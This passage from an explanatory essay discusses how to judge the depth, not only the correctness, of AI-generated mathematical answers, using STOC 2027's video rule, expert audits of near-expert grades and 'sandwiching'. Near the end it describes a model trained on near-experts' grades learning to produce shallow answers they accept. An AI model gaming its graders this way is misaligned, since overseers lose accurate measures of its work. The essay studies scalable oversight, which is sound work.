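Checking by computer that an answer is correct doesn't measure its depth. A program can check that a particular large number is prime, and the result may interest nobody. A better-known example is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases, and Georges Gonthier completed a fully computer-checked version in 2005. Nobody seriously doubts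 the theorem, but many mathematicians were disappointed that the proof gave so little sense of why four colours are enough.

Graders usually judge correctness and depth together, but in mathematics a computer can check whether a result is correct. People still have to judge whether it explains something, connects different areas or introduces an idea that others can use. A model rewarded only for computer-checked proofs gets no direct reward for these qualities.

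The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules partly for this reason. The STOC 2027 program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). For 2027, every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

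The video is a sensible test of whether an author understands the paper, because someone who doesn't will find it hard to say which idea makes the proof work. It also helps reviewers find that idea faster. But it is weaker evidence about the depth of the result, since an author can understand a shallow theorem perfectly. An author could also rehearse a script written by a model, and reviewers can't question a recording. A short live conversation would be harder to fake but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

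### Auditing the grades

A team can measure how often its graders are fooled if deep experts are available to grade at least some of the answers. Suppose near-experts, perhaps helped by model-written critiques, have graded 10,000 answers and marked 1,000 as deep. Deep experts then re-grade a random sample of 100 of those 1,000 and reject 30.

An estimated 30 per cent of the "deep" marks are wrong. With 100 answers re-graded, the 95 per cent interval is about 22 to 40 per cent, so roughly 220 to 400 of the 1,000 marks are probably wrong. Re-grading 400 answers would narrow the interval to about 26 to 35 per cent if the same share were rejected.

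The experts should not know the original grades. If they know that every answer was marked "deep", they may hesitate to reject any, or look too hard for reasons to. The team can avoid this by mixing in 100 of the 9,000 answers that the near-experts marked down, which also lets it estimate how many deep answers the near-experts missed. If the experts find 5 deep answers among those 100, the near-experts probably missed about 450 in total and found only about 700 of 1,150, or 61 per cent. This second estimate is much less certain, because the 95 per cent interval around 5 in 100 runs from about 2 to 11 per cent.

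Deep experts make mistakes too. Suppose they wrongly reject 10 per cent of deep answers and wrongly accept 10 per cent of shallow ones. If a fraction f of the sample is shallow, they will reject 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) of it. If they reject 30 per cent of the sample, the true share of shallow answers would be 25 per cent. To estimate the experts' error rates, the team could have two of them grade each answer separately and then investigate the disagreements.

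The same design could directly test whether an aid helps people recognise depth, which the experiments on known answers can't do. Near-experts grade some answers with critiques or debates and others without, and deep experts then check both sets. Researchers call this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the people it assists and that of the experts who check the results.

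An audit also goes out of date. If the team trains a model on the near-experts' grades, the model may learn to write the kind of shallow answer they accept, and the false rate could rise from 30 per cent to 50 per cent even if the graders don't change. The team would need to audit a new sample after each round of training.

None of this works without a deep expert, and there may not be one for a new field or for an answer that goes further than anyone has gone. The team can still run audits on easier questions, but the results may not carry over. If the false rate is 10 per cent on undergraduate questions, 20 per cent on graduate questions and 30 per cent on research questions, it could be much higher on questions that no researcher understands. The team could also keep the answers until the field catches up, much as Goldman's novice waits for the eclipse. That might show which grades were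 right, but too late for a model that had already trained on them.
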